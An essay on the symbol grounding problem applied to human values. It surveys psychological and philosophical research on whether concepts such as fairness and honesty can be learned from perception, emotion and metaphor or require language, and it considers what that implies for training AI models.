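# Which human values can be grounded in perception, and which only in language?

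## What it means for a value to be grounded

People learn some concepts from examples, as a child learns what a dog is by seeing dogs. Most people learn others, such as parole or inflation, through explanations. Value concepts, meaning the ability to tell what counts as helpful, fair, honest and so on, don't clearly belong to either group. Psychologists and philosophers have explored this question by studying infants, animals and deaf people who grew up without a shared language. It now matters to AI researchers too, because they train models on text, images, video and recorded behaviour, and each kind of data may convey some values but not others.

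In a silent film, a man leans over a fence, stretching for a parcel just out of reach, and a woman picks it up and hands it to him. The act seems helpful, because his stretching shows what he wanted and she got it for him. Whether it was fair depends on who else had a claim to the parcel. More footage might show that three neighbours filled it together and that two went home with nothing, but it would not show that those two had agreed the week before to give up their shares. Honesty is harder still to judge. Perhaps the woman had told the man that the parcel held a camera, knowing that it held a brick. Earlier footage of her packing the brick would reveal what she knew, but the silent film would not reveal what she told him.

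So the same few seconds contain most of what is needed to judge helpfulness, some of what is needed to judge fairness, and very little of what is needed to judge honesty.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the general version of this problem the symbol grounding problem. It asks how symbols could come to mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who interpret its output. A symbol, in Harnad's sense, is an arbitrary token, such as a mark on paper or a state inside a computer, and a system can manipulate such tokens by rules that refer only to their shapes. Similarly, someone using a dictionary in a language they can't read could look up one unknown word after another without ever learning what any of them means. Harnad's answer was that some symbols must connect to the world through abilities that are not symbolic,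 such as detecting things, sorting them and acting on them. Grounding is this connection, which gives a concept its meaning by tying it to something other than more symbols.

*Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* (Reinboth and Farkaš, 2022) illustrates the problem with a traveller who arrives in a country where every word and gesture is unfamiliar. The traveller sees mouths and hands moving clearly but understands nothing, because he or she can't relate the signs to anything already known. Seeing a sign is not enough to know what it stands for, which matters for what a camera can and cannot supply.

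A learner can get the missing link in two ways. Direct grounding is learning a concept from encounters with its instances. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what the word "red" means. They answer that it is a colour, or they bring up wavelengths and the cells of the eye. Children need none of this. They meet red things that people call red, and soon they can pick out others. Indirect grounding is learning a concept from words whose own meanings are already grounded. A child who knows what money, secrets and judges are can learn what a bribe is from one sentence, without ever having seen one change hands. The sentence works only if its words already mean something to the child, either through encounters or through earlier definitions that lead back to encounters. (Studies of dictionaries have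 asked how small the starting stock of directly grounded words could be.)

If Harnad is right, no value can be grounded in language alone. Someone who learned about bribery entirely from books still relies indirectly on encounters with people, wants and possessions. Values can still differ in whether a learner could get to them from such encounters without words, and this is what it means here to ask whether a value needs language.

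### Two pathways, and where they blur

Reinboth and Farkaš divide the sources of meaning into two pathways. The first, which they call embodiment, includes sensing, acting, emotions, and interoception (the sense of the body's internal state). The second is indirect and runs through social interaction and, above all, language. They treat abstractness as a matter of degree because concepts draw on the two pathways in different proportions. The instances of an abstract concept share no look, sound or feel, a description that fits "democracy" better than "pain". Reinboth and Farkaš also argue that all concepts, including mathematical ones, ultimately come from the bodily pathway. Other researchers think language can become a foundation in its own right, and theories of how experience supports abstract concepts differ considerably on this point.

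The scheme is useful, but its lines do not fall quite where a question about values needs them.

The bodily pathway includes much more than perception. Perception is information from the outward senses, including the sight of other people acting. Experience also includes bodily feeling, emotion and one's own action. A child whose brother takes the larger slice of cake sees two slices and also feels cheated, and much of what the child learns about fairness may come from that feeling. A camera records the slices but not the feeling, so evidence that children learn fairness from experience gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that a machine could learn fairness from video.

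The social pathway has the opposite problem, since it groups language with all other social interaction. Silent footage of a playground shows children sharing, snatching, refusing, comforting and sulking. If a learner picked up something about kindness from such footage, Reinboth and Farkaš could reasonably credit the social pathway, even though language played no part. This overlap hardly matters for a concept like "red", but values are largely about how people treat each other, so much of the evidence will come from nonverbal social interaction.

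### Concreteness ratings

Psychologists have a rough measure of how far a word's meaning depends on experience or on language. For *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) recruited more than 4,000 people in the United States online to rate words from 1, labelled "Abstract (language based)", to 5, labelled "Concrete (experience based)". They aimed for about 30 raters per word and published averages for 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions. The instructions explained the scale by asking how one would teach each word. You could teach "sweet" by having someone eat sugar, and "jump" by jumping. The instructions contrasted these with "justice", which has no simple demonstration, so people have to explain it with other words.

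Words close to the values at issue are rated near the bottom for concreteness. The table's averages for "sailing", "loving", "equality" and "deafening" come from the paper by Brysbaert and colleagues. The others come from a copy of the same data, *concreteness ratings*, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face.

| Word | Average rating (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) |
|---|---|
| sled | 5.00 |
| sailing | 4.17 |
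| pushiness | 2.48 |
| well-mannered | 2.25 |
| spitefulness | 1.80 |
| loving | 1.73 |
| untruthfulness | 1.73 |
| equality | 1.41 |
| deafening | 1.41 |

All 28 people who rated "sled" gave it a 5. The word "value" is at the other end of the scale. *Can you feel meaning?*, a 2026 study of spirituality and abstract concepts, included it with "peace", "democracy" and "principle" in a set of highly abstract words, all rated between 1.25 and 1.90. Pushiness and good manners, which can be seen in a person's behavior from across a room, score higher than untruthfulness or equality. This may hint at a pattern among the low scores, but a handful of words can't establish it.

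The last row of the table is a good reason not to take the ratings at face value, even though they strongly suggest that people understand values through language. "Deafening" ties with "equality", yet nobody learns what "deafening" means mainly from a definition. When other researchers asked people how strongly they experience the word by hearing, it got 5.00, the top score. Brysbaert and colleagues had told their raters to consider all the senses and their own actions, but the raters seem to have thought mostly of sight and touch. Across the words they could compare, concreteness rose with how strongly people see or touch a thing (correlations of 0.45 and 0.41) and fell slightly with how strongly they hear it (−0.26). Connell and Lynott (2012) had already concluded that such ratings mix two different criteria and do not directly measure a concept's perceptual content.

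The concreteness score for "loving" raises a different doubt, because it is far below the score for "sailing" although, as Brysbaert and colleagues point out, many more of the raters must have loved than sailed. The raters also saw each word with no context, as *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* notes, so a rater who saw "fair" may well have thought of a fairground. And a rater who has just read that "justice" is a typical abstract word cannot rate it independently.

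The ratings probably capture how people who can already talk would explain a word to someone else. The quickest way to explain "equality" is with other words, even if a person first learned about it as a child from unequal slices of cake. The history of moral vocabulary is also compatible with a role for experience, since Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, found that English words tended to shift from concrete to abstract meanings as they became moral terms. So although a low rating is decent evidence that the instances of a value don't look alike, it is poor evidence about how anyone first learned to recognise them.

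Words' abstractness ratings form two clusters, one abstract and one concrete, whereas a single smooth scale would usually put most words in the middle. Some researchers take this as a sign that there are two kinds of concept. Reinboth and Farkaš prefer a continuum of abstractness, which is compatible with the ratings because a continuum can have clusters near both ends. Still, it would be a mistake to picture the values as evenly spread between perception and language.

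### Recognising a value, extending it and holding it

"She understands fairness" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from letting evidence for one of them count for another.

Saying that a value such as fairness is grounded for a person can mean that she recognises instances of it. Shown scenes of people dividing things, she can sort the fair ones from the unfair ones, much as she would sort dogs from cats.

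Grounding a value such as fairness can also mean that a learner can say what it requires in cases unlike any she has met. Suppose she has seen hundreds of children split sweets equally, and now sees two adults share the pay for a job on which one worked three hours and the other worked one. If she judges by resemblance, she will approve an equal split because it looks like all the fair cases so far, and many people would say she is wrong. To do better, she needs some grasp of why the earlier splits were fair. It is an open question whether more examples would give her that or whether somebody has to explain it.

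Recognising and extending are both parts of having the value concept. Holding a value is different from having the concept, because it means being moved to act by the value. A con artist must be very good at recognising what honest people do and say in order to imitate them, but does not hold honesty as a value. A small child who hurries to pick up what an adult has dropped may be moved by something like helpfulness long before being able to explain what helpfulness requires.

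These abilities can occur in almost any combination, so each piece of evidence has to be matched to the ability it supports. Much of the research on infants uses looking-time experiments, in which researchers treat longer looking as a sign that an event surprised the infant. These experiments show at most that infants can tell some scenes from others. A language model that writes a sensible answer about how to divide an inheritance shows some ability to extend the concept. The answer does not show whether the model could recognize an unfair division on film without a verbal description, or whether it would divide anything fairly itself.

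### Two ways of needing language

The claim that a value "needs language" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people learn the value through words, or that words are part of what people judge by that value.

In a village where the eldest child inherits the house and the others divide the fields, a newcomer would struggle to learn the custom by watching, since inheritances are rare and the reasons for each division are invisible. In practice, somebody has to explain it, although a patient enough observer might conceivably learn it another way. The custom is still about who gets which house and which field, and those are physical things rather than words.

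Whether someone kept a promise depends on whether a later act matches an earlier commitment, which people usually make in words. Even a learner who was never taught about promises, and pieced the idea together from seeing who got angry with whom, would have to understand what each person had said to tell a broken promise from a kept one. Honesty mostly depends on language too, because definitions of lying typically refer to what a speaker states and believes, although a nod or a false trail can also mislead.

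This difference determines whether more data without language could teach the value. If language is only a means of teaching it, hours of video, or rewards and punishments for the learner's own acts, might in principle replace the explanation, though inefficiently. If the value applies to words themselves, wordless data omits what is being judged. A system trained on silent film might learn to predict that people who open parcels and find bricks tend to become angry, but it could not distinguish a seller who lied from one who packed the wrong box and never said anything false.

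### Text, speech and sign

Text is not language, as Kennington puts it. Many languages have no writing system, and children learn to speak or sign before they learn to read. Discussions of AI easily conflate the two. A child who hears "that's not fair" can usually see what the words are about, such as two unequal slices of cake, and hear the speaker's cross voice, so the child gets the word together with an instance of it. A model trained only on text gets the same sentence surrounded by other sentences. A finding that children learn a value with the help of talk would therefore not show that a person or a model could learn it from text, because the talk came with a visible situation that the text lacks.

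Silent data can still contain language. A film of two people signing to each other, for example, can contain statements, promises and lies. Non-linguistic data, in the strict sense, means images, silent video, recorded behaviour, and rewards and punishments, with no words attached in any form. This excludes signing, subtitles and labels, as well as most of the pictures that AI developers use. A vision-language model, which learns from images together with text, may sort photographs of kind and unkind acts very well, but its training captions have already given it the words people use for those acts.

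## Abstract concepts built from situations, feelings and metaphors

People can't see or touch fairness itself, but they can remember being cheated, and those memories can include faces, slices of cake and anger. Several theories propose ways that experiences like these could form an abstract concept. They are based on remembered situations, emotions, or metaphors that use physical terms, as when English speakers call an honest person "straight".

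### Situations

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) argued that people think with traces of what they have perceived. Someone who encounters a dog attends to parts of the experience, such as the fur or the bark, and stores them in memory as what Barsalou calls perceptual symbols. As memories of dogs accumulate, they form a "simulator", which can produce any number of partial re-enactments, or simulations, of dogs. On this theory, having the concept of a dog means being able to run such simulations.

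Barsalou also considered "true", a harder case than "dog". Suppose someone tells you that there is a balloon above a cloud outside. You imagine the scene, then look out of the window and compare what you see with what you imagined. If they match, you might say "It's true". If there is no balloon, they don't match, and you might say "It's false". The concept of truth is the experience of a successful match, which people learn to re-enact after making many such comparisons.

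Barsalou thinks any abstract concept could work this way, given a background sequence of events, attention to the relevant part, and awareness of what is going on in one's own mind. He writes that a theory using only perception of the outside world could not represent abstract concepts at all. He calls his theory perceptual, but it doesn't support the idea that watching the world is enough to form these concepts, because he counts emotions and noticing one's own act of comparing as perception.

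Barsalou suspects that the experience behind "true" and "false" begins at birth or earlier. In his account, a baby expects food or comfort, and is content when it comes and upset when it doesn't. If he is right, a child implicitly grasps truth long before learning the word. But his evidence is mostly everyday observation of babies, and a hungry baby could cry without comparing what it expected with what happened.

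He says in one sentence that a lie leads the hearer to imagine a situation as real, while the liar represents it as not real. To recognise a lie, then, an onlooker has to keep track of what both people have in mind and the statement that connects them.

Barsalou's method is easy to apply to "fair", although he did not analyse that word himself. Two sisters wash a neighbour's car together, and the neighbour gives all the money to the older one. The washing and the payment are the background. The younger sister expected half, and she focuses on the mismatch between the division she imagined and the one she sees. This seems a good description of the moment when a child feels that something is unfair.

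The same description also fits a spoiled child who expected all the money and got half. She imagined one division and saw another, but nobody treated her unfairly. The theory could exclude her case by counting only expectations about what each sister ought to get, not what she hopes to get. It would then rely mainly on the idea of what people ought to get, and would still have to explain where that idea comes from. In Barsalou's account of anger, a blocked goal is also an imagined situation that fails to match the real one.

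He also points out that even if simulations could represent a concept, only evidence from people can show that people represent it that way.

### What people list when they think of abstract words

In *Situating Abstract Concepts*, Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings (2004) asked people what came to mind for three abstract concepts (truth, freedom and invention), for concrete ones such as bird and sofa, and for intermediate ones such as cooking. For all of them, people described situations, with agents, objects, settings, events and mental states. They said more about objects and places for the concrete concepts, and more about people, communication, institutions and beliefs for the abstract ones. The researchers found the similarities more striking than the differences, though three abstract concepts are very few to generalise from.

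Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, used far more words: 296 abstract German nouns. They showed each noun to ten of 60 people at Ulm University and asked for about four properties, situations or associations. Two coders then sorted the answers. For "sympathy", they would count "hug" as a sensory or motor property, "friends" as social, "joy" as an inner state, and "sun" as a verbal association.

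On average, 34% of the answers for a word were sensory or motor, 33% concerned inner states and emotions, 26% were verbal associations, and 8% were social. These shares varied widely between words, with the sensory and motor share ranging from zero to 92%. After setting aside ten outliers, the researchers sorted the remaining words into three clusters.

| Examples | Words in cluster | Sensory or motor | Inner states and emotions | Social | Verbal associations |
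|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| observation, insight, fitness | 131 | 46% | 26% | 4% | 24% |
| nightmare, argument, criticism | 113 | 26% | 44% | 12% | 19% |
| present, theory, dignity | 42 | 19% | 26% | 5% | 51% |

Abstract concepts differ in how much they come from experience and how much from language, so each has to be examined separately. "Dignity" drew mostly verbal associations, while "argument" drew mostly feelings and other inner states. Values could easily differ just as much.

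The German study also suggests that, among fairly abstract words, abstractness has more to do with what goes on inside people than with how much a word depends on other words. A separate group rated how abstract each noun was. Nouns that drew more answers about inner states tended to be rated more abstract (a correlation of −0.35 with concreteness), but the share of verbal associations was almost unrelated to the ratings (−0.09). This complicates the interpretation of the ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues, whose scale labelled its abstract end "language based".

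These lists are still weaker evidence for grounding than they look. Someone who had learned about sympathy entirely from novels could also write "hug", and a language model can produce such a list with no experience of hugging. The coders agreed on only 77% of the answers, and their category of verbal associations included any answer related to the word only by theme, so the 26% figure doesn't estimate how much people learned through language. Harpaintner and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't formally decide between theories. If people had listed no feelings or sights, though, that would have been strong evidence against theories like Barsalou's.

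Reaction times also offer some support. People usually process abstract words more slowly than concrete ones. *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task* describes experiments in which this delay disappeared once researchers matched the words for how easily people could think of a context for them. Perhaps people process "justice" slowly because it doesn't bring a particular situation to mind. But a context can be a sentence someone has read as well as an event they have lived through.

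### Feelings

Some researchers give emotion a larger role. Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues proposed that emotion makes up for the sensory content that abstract words lack, as Winter (2023) recounts in *Abstract concepts and emotion*. They had unexpectedly found that people processed abstract words faster than concrete ones after controlling for other differences between the words. The advantage disappeared when they also controlled for how pleasant or unpleasant each word was, which suggested that emotion had produced it.

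The later evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues used similar controls and found that emotion sped up responses to concrete words but not abstract ones. A brain-imaging study by Vigliocco's group found that a word's pleasantness affected activity in an emotion-related region only if the word was abstract, but later studies did not find this pattern.

Winter then examined word ratings from ten languages. In eight of them, strongly positive and strongly negative words tended to be more abstract than neutral ones, as the theory predicts. Mandarin and Cantonese did not show this pattern. A model covering all ten languages explained only 13% of the variation in concreteness. When Winter measured abstractness without using concreteness ratings, concrete concepts were more emotional than abstract ones. Winter concludes that emotion could ground at most a small subset of abstract concepts.

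Values might well belong to that subset. Few people feel anything about "ratio", but most feel something about cruelty. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2005), in *Passionate Thoughts*, defends Hume's old claim that people build all their ideas from stored perceptions. He grants that nobody can paint a mental picture of justice, and answers that different kinds of abstract idea need different explanations. For moral ideas, his explanation is emotion. The argument goes roughly like this:

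1. All concepts derive from perception, so moral concepts must too.
2. Bad acts have no look or sound in common, so the outward senses can't supply the concept of moral badness.
3. Emotions are also perceptions, namely perceptions of changes in one's own body.
4. Acts that people consider bad cause such changes in them.
5. So recognising that an act is bad consists in perceiving the bodily change it causes.

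The first premise is the empiricism that Prinz is trying to defend, so the argument won't persuade anyone who rejects empiricism. Someone who accepts empiricism could still doubt the last step. Bad acts might cause bodily changes because people have already recognised that the acts are bad.

Prinz has also argued from evidence about how people judge, as has the philosopher Hanno Sauer. Both hold that people can't make moral judgements without emotions, that emotions are enough to produce such judgements, and that the best explanation is that moral judgements consist of emotions. In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient. Eggers also argues that the conclusion would not be secure even if they were both. For example, a lamp may come on when, and only when, someone closes a switch,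 without the light consisting of the switch.

A judge who has sentenced hundreds of fraudsters might read one more file, feel nothing in response, and correctly conclude that the accused did something wrong. If recognising wrongness consists in perceiving a bodily change, she didn't recognise that the act was wrong.

A defender of Prinz can reply that her verdict is second-hand. A colour-blind man can say that ripe tomatoes are red, but he relies on people who can see the colour. Similarly, someone who makes an appraisal without any feeling behind it might only be deferring to the appraisals of people who do feel something. This reply has some force against a judge who has never felt anything about fraud, because "wrong" might mean nothing to her beyond "what other people condemn".

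Deference works less well as an explanation if the file describes a new kind of fraud. She can work out who deceived whom, and what the victims lost, before there is anyone else's reaction to defer to. Her earlier anger at other frauds may have taught her what to look for. Feeling would then be part of how she acquired the concept. This claim is weaker than Prinz's but more plausible, and it is enough to give emotion a role in grounding.

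Violations of honesty and fairness can feel the same. If a colleague lies to you about a bonus, or takes your half of it, you will probably be angry either way. You can tell from your anger that something is wrong, but not whether it was a lie or an unfair division.

Research on the vocabulary of disgust suggests that feelings distinguish between kinds of wrongs, but only coarsely. Piazza et al. (2017) describe how the phrase "grossed out" brought to mind things like blood, vomit and dead bodies, whereas cheating and lying appeared together among the moral offences. They also cite work by Russell and colleagues, in which people used "moral disgust" much like "anger" in response to injustice or violations of rights, and more like "grossed out" in response to someone urinating in public. These studies examined words for feelings, and the feelings themselves might be more finely divided, but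 the studies provide no evidence that lying has a feeling of its own.

A lie can also cause no bad feeling. Friends who plan a surprise party may tell the guest of honour that they are busy that evening, and she may be delighted when she finds out. She can still tell that what they said was untrue and that they knew it, so she doesn't need anger to recognise the lie.

So emotion may do more to explain why people care about honesty than how they recognise it. Emotion is plausibly part of what it means to hold a value.

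### Metaphors

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed that people understand abstract matters by reusing what they know about physical ones. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) summarise the theory in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*. In this account, people's many journeys from a starting point along a path to a goal leave behind a simple pattern, called an image schema. People then apply the pattern to less tangible things, such as love, when they say "look how far we've come".

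Moral language uses many such metaphors. English speakers call a good person upright or clean and a bad one crooked or dirty. In Chinese, the words for justice and for an upright character both contain *zhèng*, which means standard or unbent, while expressions for bad ideas and dishonest methods contain *wāi*, which means skewed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological Metaphor Mapping of Moral Concepts in Chinese Culture*, tested whether the metaphor of uprightness affects thought as well as speech. They showed 34 college students 20 moral words, such as "honesty", and 20 immoral ones, such as "betrayal". Each word appeared once in normal print and once twisted with image-editing software. The students pressed one key if the word was moral and another if it was immoral.

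Response times to words in twisted print give at best partial support to the idea that people understand immorality as crookedness. Twisting the print slowed responses to moral words from 690 to 747 milliseconds. It should also have sped up responses to immoral words, but those took 747 milliseconds in normal print and 746 in twisted print. Accuracy on immoral words rose slightly with twisting, from 95% to 97%.

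Even a perfect result would have other explanations. Twisted print is unpleasant to read, so people may find it harder to associate with any pleasant word, moral or not. The students had also grown up with a language in which words for justice contain a character meaning "unbent", so they could have learned the link between morality and straightness from the language rather than from bodily experience. To tell which was the source, researchers would need to test people who know what straight and crooked objects are like but have never heard those words used to describe someone's morals.

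Barsalou's more basic objection is that someone who knows only that anger is like hot liquid bursting out of a container does not know what anger is. People need some direct knowledge of anger before they can tell which features of the liquid carry over. Similarly, a child who hears that honest people are straight has no way to guess that this is about what they say and believe rather than how they stand, so the metaphor can only enrich a concept of honesty that the child already has.

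*Boundaries to grounding abstract concepts* (2018) also questions how far concrete concepts are grounded, since recent research suggests that the senses and movement may play only a limited part in them. If so, metaphors based on concrete concepts give abstract ones less grounding than Lakoff and Johnson supposed. Theories that combine experience with language may explain abstract concepts better.

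### Telling one value from another

All these accounts explain what values have in common better than what separates them. People get angry at both lies and unfair divisions, and they call both liars and corrupt officials "crooked". Situations separate the values better, because a typical lie involves somebody talking and a typical unfair division involves something to divide. But one situation can involve both dishonesty and unfairness, as when a seller lies about how many apples are in a bag and so keeps more than his share of the money. The learner then has to work out which part of the situation each value is about, whereas in Barsalou's account the learner already knows where to direct attention.

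Theories that leave out experience also face this problem. *Metacognition and abstract concepts* points out that giving a mind one symbol for fear and another for anger doesn't explain what makes each symbol stand for its emotion. The thinker must also apply the two symbols differently in some way. Likewise, having the separate words "honest" and "fair" isn't enough to know how their meanings differ, although hearing how other people use the words might be.

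The evidence for grounding in general has a related weakness. Researchers have shown that reading "kick" activates brain areas similar to those people use to kick, but not how that activity comes to represent a concept. Friedrich and colleagues support the idea that concepts depend on experience, but they complain that the proposed sources of grounding "do little more than correlate a brain state to a behavior". They also note that researchers seldom test the theories against each other. Supporters of several rival theories have cited the same well-known experiment as evidence for their own, in which sentences about moving objects towards or away from the reader affected how fast people made movements in the same directions.

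A better test is to study people who have difficulty identifying their own emotions. If emotion grounds abstract concepts, they should handle abstract words differently. Winter reports that Yao and colleagues found that this difficulty made no difference to how emotion affected responses to abstract and concrete words. But their experiment measured how adults process words they already know, so emotion could still matter when a child first learns what "unfair" means.

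## Abstract concepts learned through words

A cheated customer may not be able to tell from anger alone which part of what happened was dishonest and which part was unfair, but other people can explain it. People may learn many abstract concepts mainly through explanations like this, with a small number of directly grounded concepts supporting all the rest.

### How few words need direct grounding

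Dictionaries give a rough idea of how small that number could be. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. They left out grammatical words such as "if", used only the first meaning of each remaining word, and ignored word order.

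The question is how many words someone would have to know already to learn all the others by looking them up. A word is learnable from a starting set if every word in its definition is either in the set or learnable from it. A starting set is sufficient if every other word in the dictionary is learnable from it.

The researchers first removed every word that appears in no definition, because knowing such a word never helps anyone learn another. Some of the remaining words were then no longer used in any definition, so the researchers removed those too, and repeated the process until every word left was used to define another. About a tenth of each dictionary remained.

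They then looked for the smallest sufficient set within the remainder. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", someone who knows neither word can't learn either by looking it up, so a sufficient set must include at least one word from every such circle of definitions. Knowing a word from every circle is also enough, because there is then always some unknown word whose definition contains only known words, and the learner can learn that word next.

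| Dictionary | Words analysed | Left after removals | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | about 1,396 |

The last two figures are approximate because finding the smallest set takes so much computation that, after several days, the researchers had only come close. Still, in all four dictionaries, less than 2% of the words would be enough to define the rest.

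Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues don't think anyone learns a language this way. They expect people to keep mixing definitions with direct experience all their lives.

Every dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets, all the same size. In the ones the researchers computed, at least half the words came from a large interlocking group called the Core. People learn Core words early and use them often, but on average they rate them about as abstract as the 90% of words that the researchers had removed. The 373 words are therefore not simply a list of things like "dog" and "water". The calculation shows how many words need grounding by some means other than definition, but not that anyone could ground them by looking at things.

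### Defining "honest"

A five-word dictionary makes the difficulty easier to see. Assume that the learner already knows all the other words in these definitions.

- **honest**: saying only what you think is true, and not wanting to mislead anyone
- **say**: use words to show what you think
- **think**: take something to be true
- **true**: matching how things are, when it describes what people say
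- **want**: feel that something would be good to have

No other definition uses "honest", so it can be removed first. None of the remaining definitions then uses "want", so it can be removed too. The other three words form a circle, because the definition of "say" depends on "think", "think" on "true", and "true" on "say". A learner who knows any one of these three can look up the other two, then "want", and finally "honest".

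If a learner can rely only on sight, it matters a great deal which of the three she starts with, even though the choice makes no difference to the calculation.

"Want" seems the easiest of the four words behind "honest" to learn from examples. A toddler sees a cat scratching at a closed door, and she knows from experience what it is like to be kept from something. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people can learn the word "glee" in much the same way, when someone points to a person who looks gleeful, acts gleeful and has reason to be.

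Pointing at someone who is talking could teach a learner part of what "say" means, such as that people do it with their mouths or hands, but the learner would also have to understand what the speaker says. Perception could also teach part of "true", but the learner would again have to understand what was said. In Barsalou's example, a person checks whether there is a balloon above a cloud only after somebody has said that there is.

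"Think" is the hardest to teach by pointing. If you point at a man frowning over a chessboard, the learner may get the idea of pondering, but she won't get the idea of thinking *that* a shop is shut, because a man who thinks so may look just like a man who thinks it is open. Seeing him turn round and go home may help, but he might be going home because he forgot his wallet.

Some evidence suggests that "think" is hard to learn from watching. Granito, Scorolli and Borghi (2015), in *Naming a Lego World*, describe a study by Gillette and colleagues, who showed adults silent videos of mothers with their children and asked them to guess a word the mother had said. The adults easily guessed concrete nouns. Verbs were much harder, particularly abstract ones such as "think", and for those, knowing what kind of sentence the word had appeared in helped more. But these adults already had the concept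 of thinking, so their failure to tell when a mother was talking about it is a problem for learning the word, not necessarily for having the concept.

The grammar of sentences could help children learn a word like "think". People kick a ball, but they think that something is so, for example that it is raining. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* summarises a theory by Gleitman and colleagues that children start by matching words to things they can see and then, once they know enough grammar, use the structure of a sentence to work out which aspect of a scene an unfamiliar word refers to. If this is right, children need language to learn "think", but they do not need anyone to define it for them.

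### One label for unlike things

According to the Words As social Tools theory, which the psychologist Anna Borghi helped develop, words can help people learn abstract concepts not only through definitions but also by giving different experiences the same label. Granito and colleagues give the example of "upper", which connects looking down from a skyscraper, seeing a lamp on a table and meeting someone taller than yourself. These experiences have little in common, and a person might never have grouped them without a shared label.

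According to the theory, abstract concepts are grounded in perception, action and emotion, but their instances are too varied to group through experience alone, so people rely on language more than they do for concrete concepts. *Freedom*, for example, includes both escaping from prison and running across an open field.

This account seems to fit "fair". A boy hears the word when his mother cuts a cake into equal pieces, when a teacher lets a child with a broken leg start the race early, and when his uncle pays more to the cousin who did more of the digging. If he went by looks, he would judge the race and the pay unfair, because people were treated differently in both. Hearing "that's fair" each time gives him a reason to look for something else the cases share.

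But it doesn't show him what to look for. He will also hear people call hair and weather "fair," and he has to learn that these meanings are unrelated to the one used about the cake.

On the social side of the theory, Borghi (2020) suggests in *A Future of Words* that people rely on others more for abstract concepts, because the environment constrains these concepts less. Someone unsure whether an animal in the distance is a dog can walk closer, but a closer look won't tell the boy whether it was fair to let the injured child start early, so he is more likely to ask somebody. Asking his mother and his uncle teaches him how each of them uses the word "fair", but if they use it differently, he still has to decide whom to follow.

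If language shapes abstract concepts this much, they should also differ more between speakers of different languages than concrete concepts do. *The body and the fading away of abstract concepts and words* lists this among the theory's main claims.

### Learning categories made of Lego

Granito and colleagues tested the theory by inventing categories that nobody had met before. They built six kinds of object out of Lego, with four examples of each. Objects of the same kind had similar shapes and shared a detail, such as a yellow protrusion. They also made six "abstract" categories by gluing two or three of these objects to cardboard in a particular arrangement. In one category, the two objects always touched at a single point, whatever their shapes and colours.

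Twenty-one students handled all the single objects and arrangements, then sorted photographs into six groups. For the single objects, all 21 produced exactly the groups the researchers intended, in about three minutes. The arrangements took about nine minutes, and no student matched the researchers' groups.

Eleven of the students then learned an invented name and a short description for each category, while the other ten went straight to the next test. In this test, the students saw pairs of pictures and responded when both belonged to the same category.

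| Average errors | Single objects | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Without names and descriptions | 1.31 | 14.67 |
| With names and descriptions | 0.91 | 6.69 |

Words more than halved the errors on arrangements but made no reliable difference for objects, where there were hardly any errors to prevent. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the label itself caused the improvement, because the students who learned the names also heard the rule (for instance, that the objects have one contact point) and saw the examples again while hearing it. A fairer test of the label would give some students only the name.

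The students who heard no names lacked information about other people's categories, so I would not call them bad at abstraction. The cardboard pieces could be grouped in many sensible ways, such as by colour or by which objects they included, and nothing in them indicated which grouping the researchers had chosen. A newcomer who has to learn what the people around her count as fair is in a similar position. Her task is harder, though, because fairness can depend on past promises, which are not visible, whereas the students could see the points of contact in every photograph.

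### Borrowing pictures from other words

If abstract words are grounded through more concrete ones, a model that grounds them this way should match people's concepts better than one that doesn't. Utsumi (2022) built both kinds of model in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*. Each model represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of English texts. Utsumi then added a second list, which an image-recognition network calculated from 20 photographs found by searching Flickr for the word.

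For the indirect version, Utsumi replaced the photographs for each abstract word with photographs for up to ten concrete words associated with it in the texts. For "love", the model averaged pictures for words like "kiss" and "wedding" instead of using pictures found by searching for "love" itself.

Utsumi tested how well the models could predict people's ratings of 533 words on 65 attributes, such as colour, pain and happiness. For the 116 most abstract words, the indirect model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.772 with the ratings, compared with 0.764 for the model that used each word's own photographs and 0.755 for the one that used only text.

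Adding borrowed pictures improved only slightly on text alone. "Evening" gained from its association with "dinner" and "sunset", but "truth" gained nothing. Utsumi suggests that some highly abstract words may have no closely related concrete words to borrow from. This counts against grounding honesty in perception, since honesty depends on truth, but photographs are a narrow test. Someone who learns "truth" by comparing sentences with what she sees is using her sight in a way that still pictures can't capture.

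### Children and adults with less language

If abstract concepts depend especially on language, people with language difficulties should find them especially hard. In *Learning Abstract Words and Concepts*, Ponari, Norbury and colleagues (2018) tested this with children aged 8 to 13 who had developmental language disorder, meaning their language was well behind their age for no obvious reason such as deafness. The children did not have disproportionate trouble with abstract words. The researchers conclude that language matters for learning all kinds of words and has no special role in learning abstract ones.

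Three of the same researchers had described tests of this kind in more detail a year earlier, in *The Role of Linguistic Information in Learning Abstract Words* (Vigliocco, Ponari and Norbury, 2017). Eighteen children with language impairment explained words to a cartoon alien who was learning English. Their definitions averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.63 for other children of the same age. The gap was not reliably wider for abstract words than for concrete ones. The children also had to tell real words from invented ones, and only one of them did unusually badly on abstract words compared with concrete ones.

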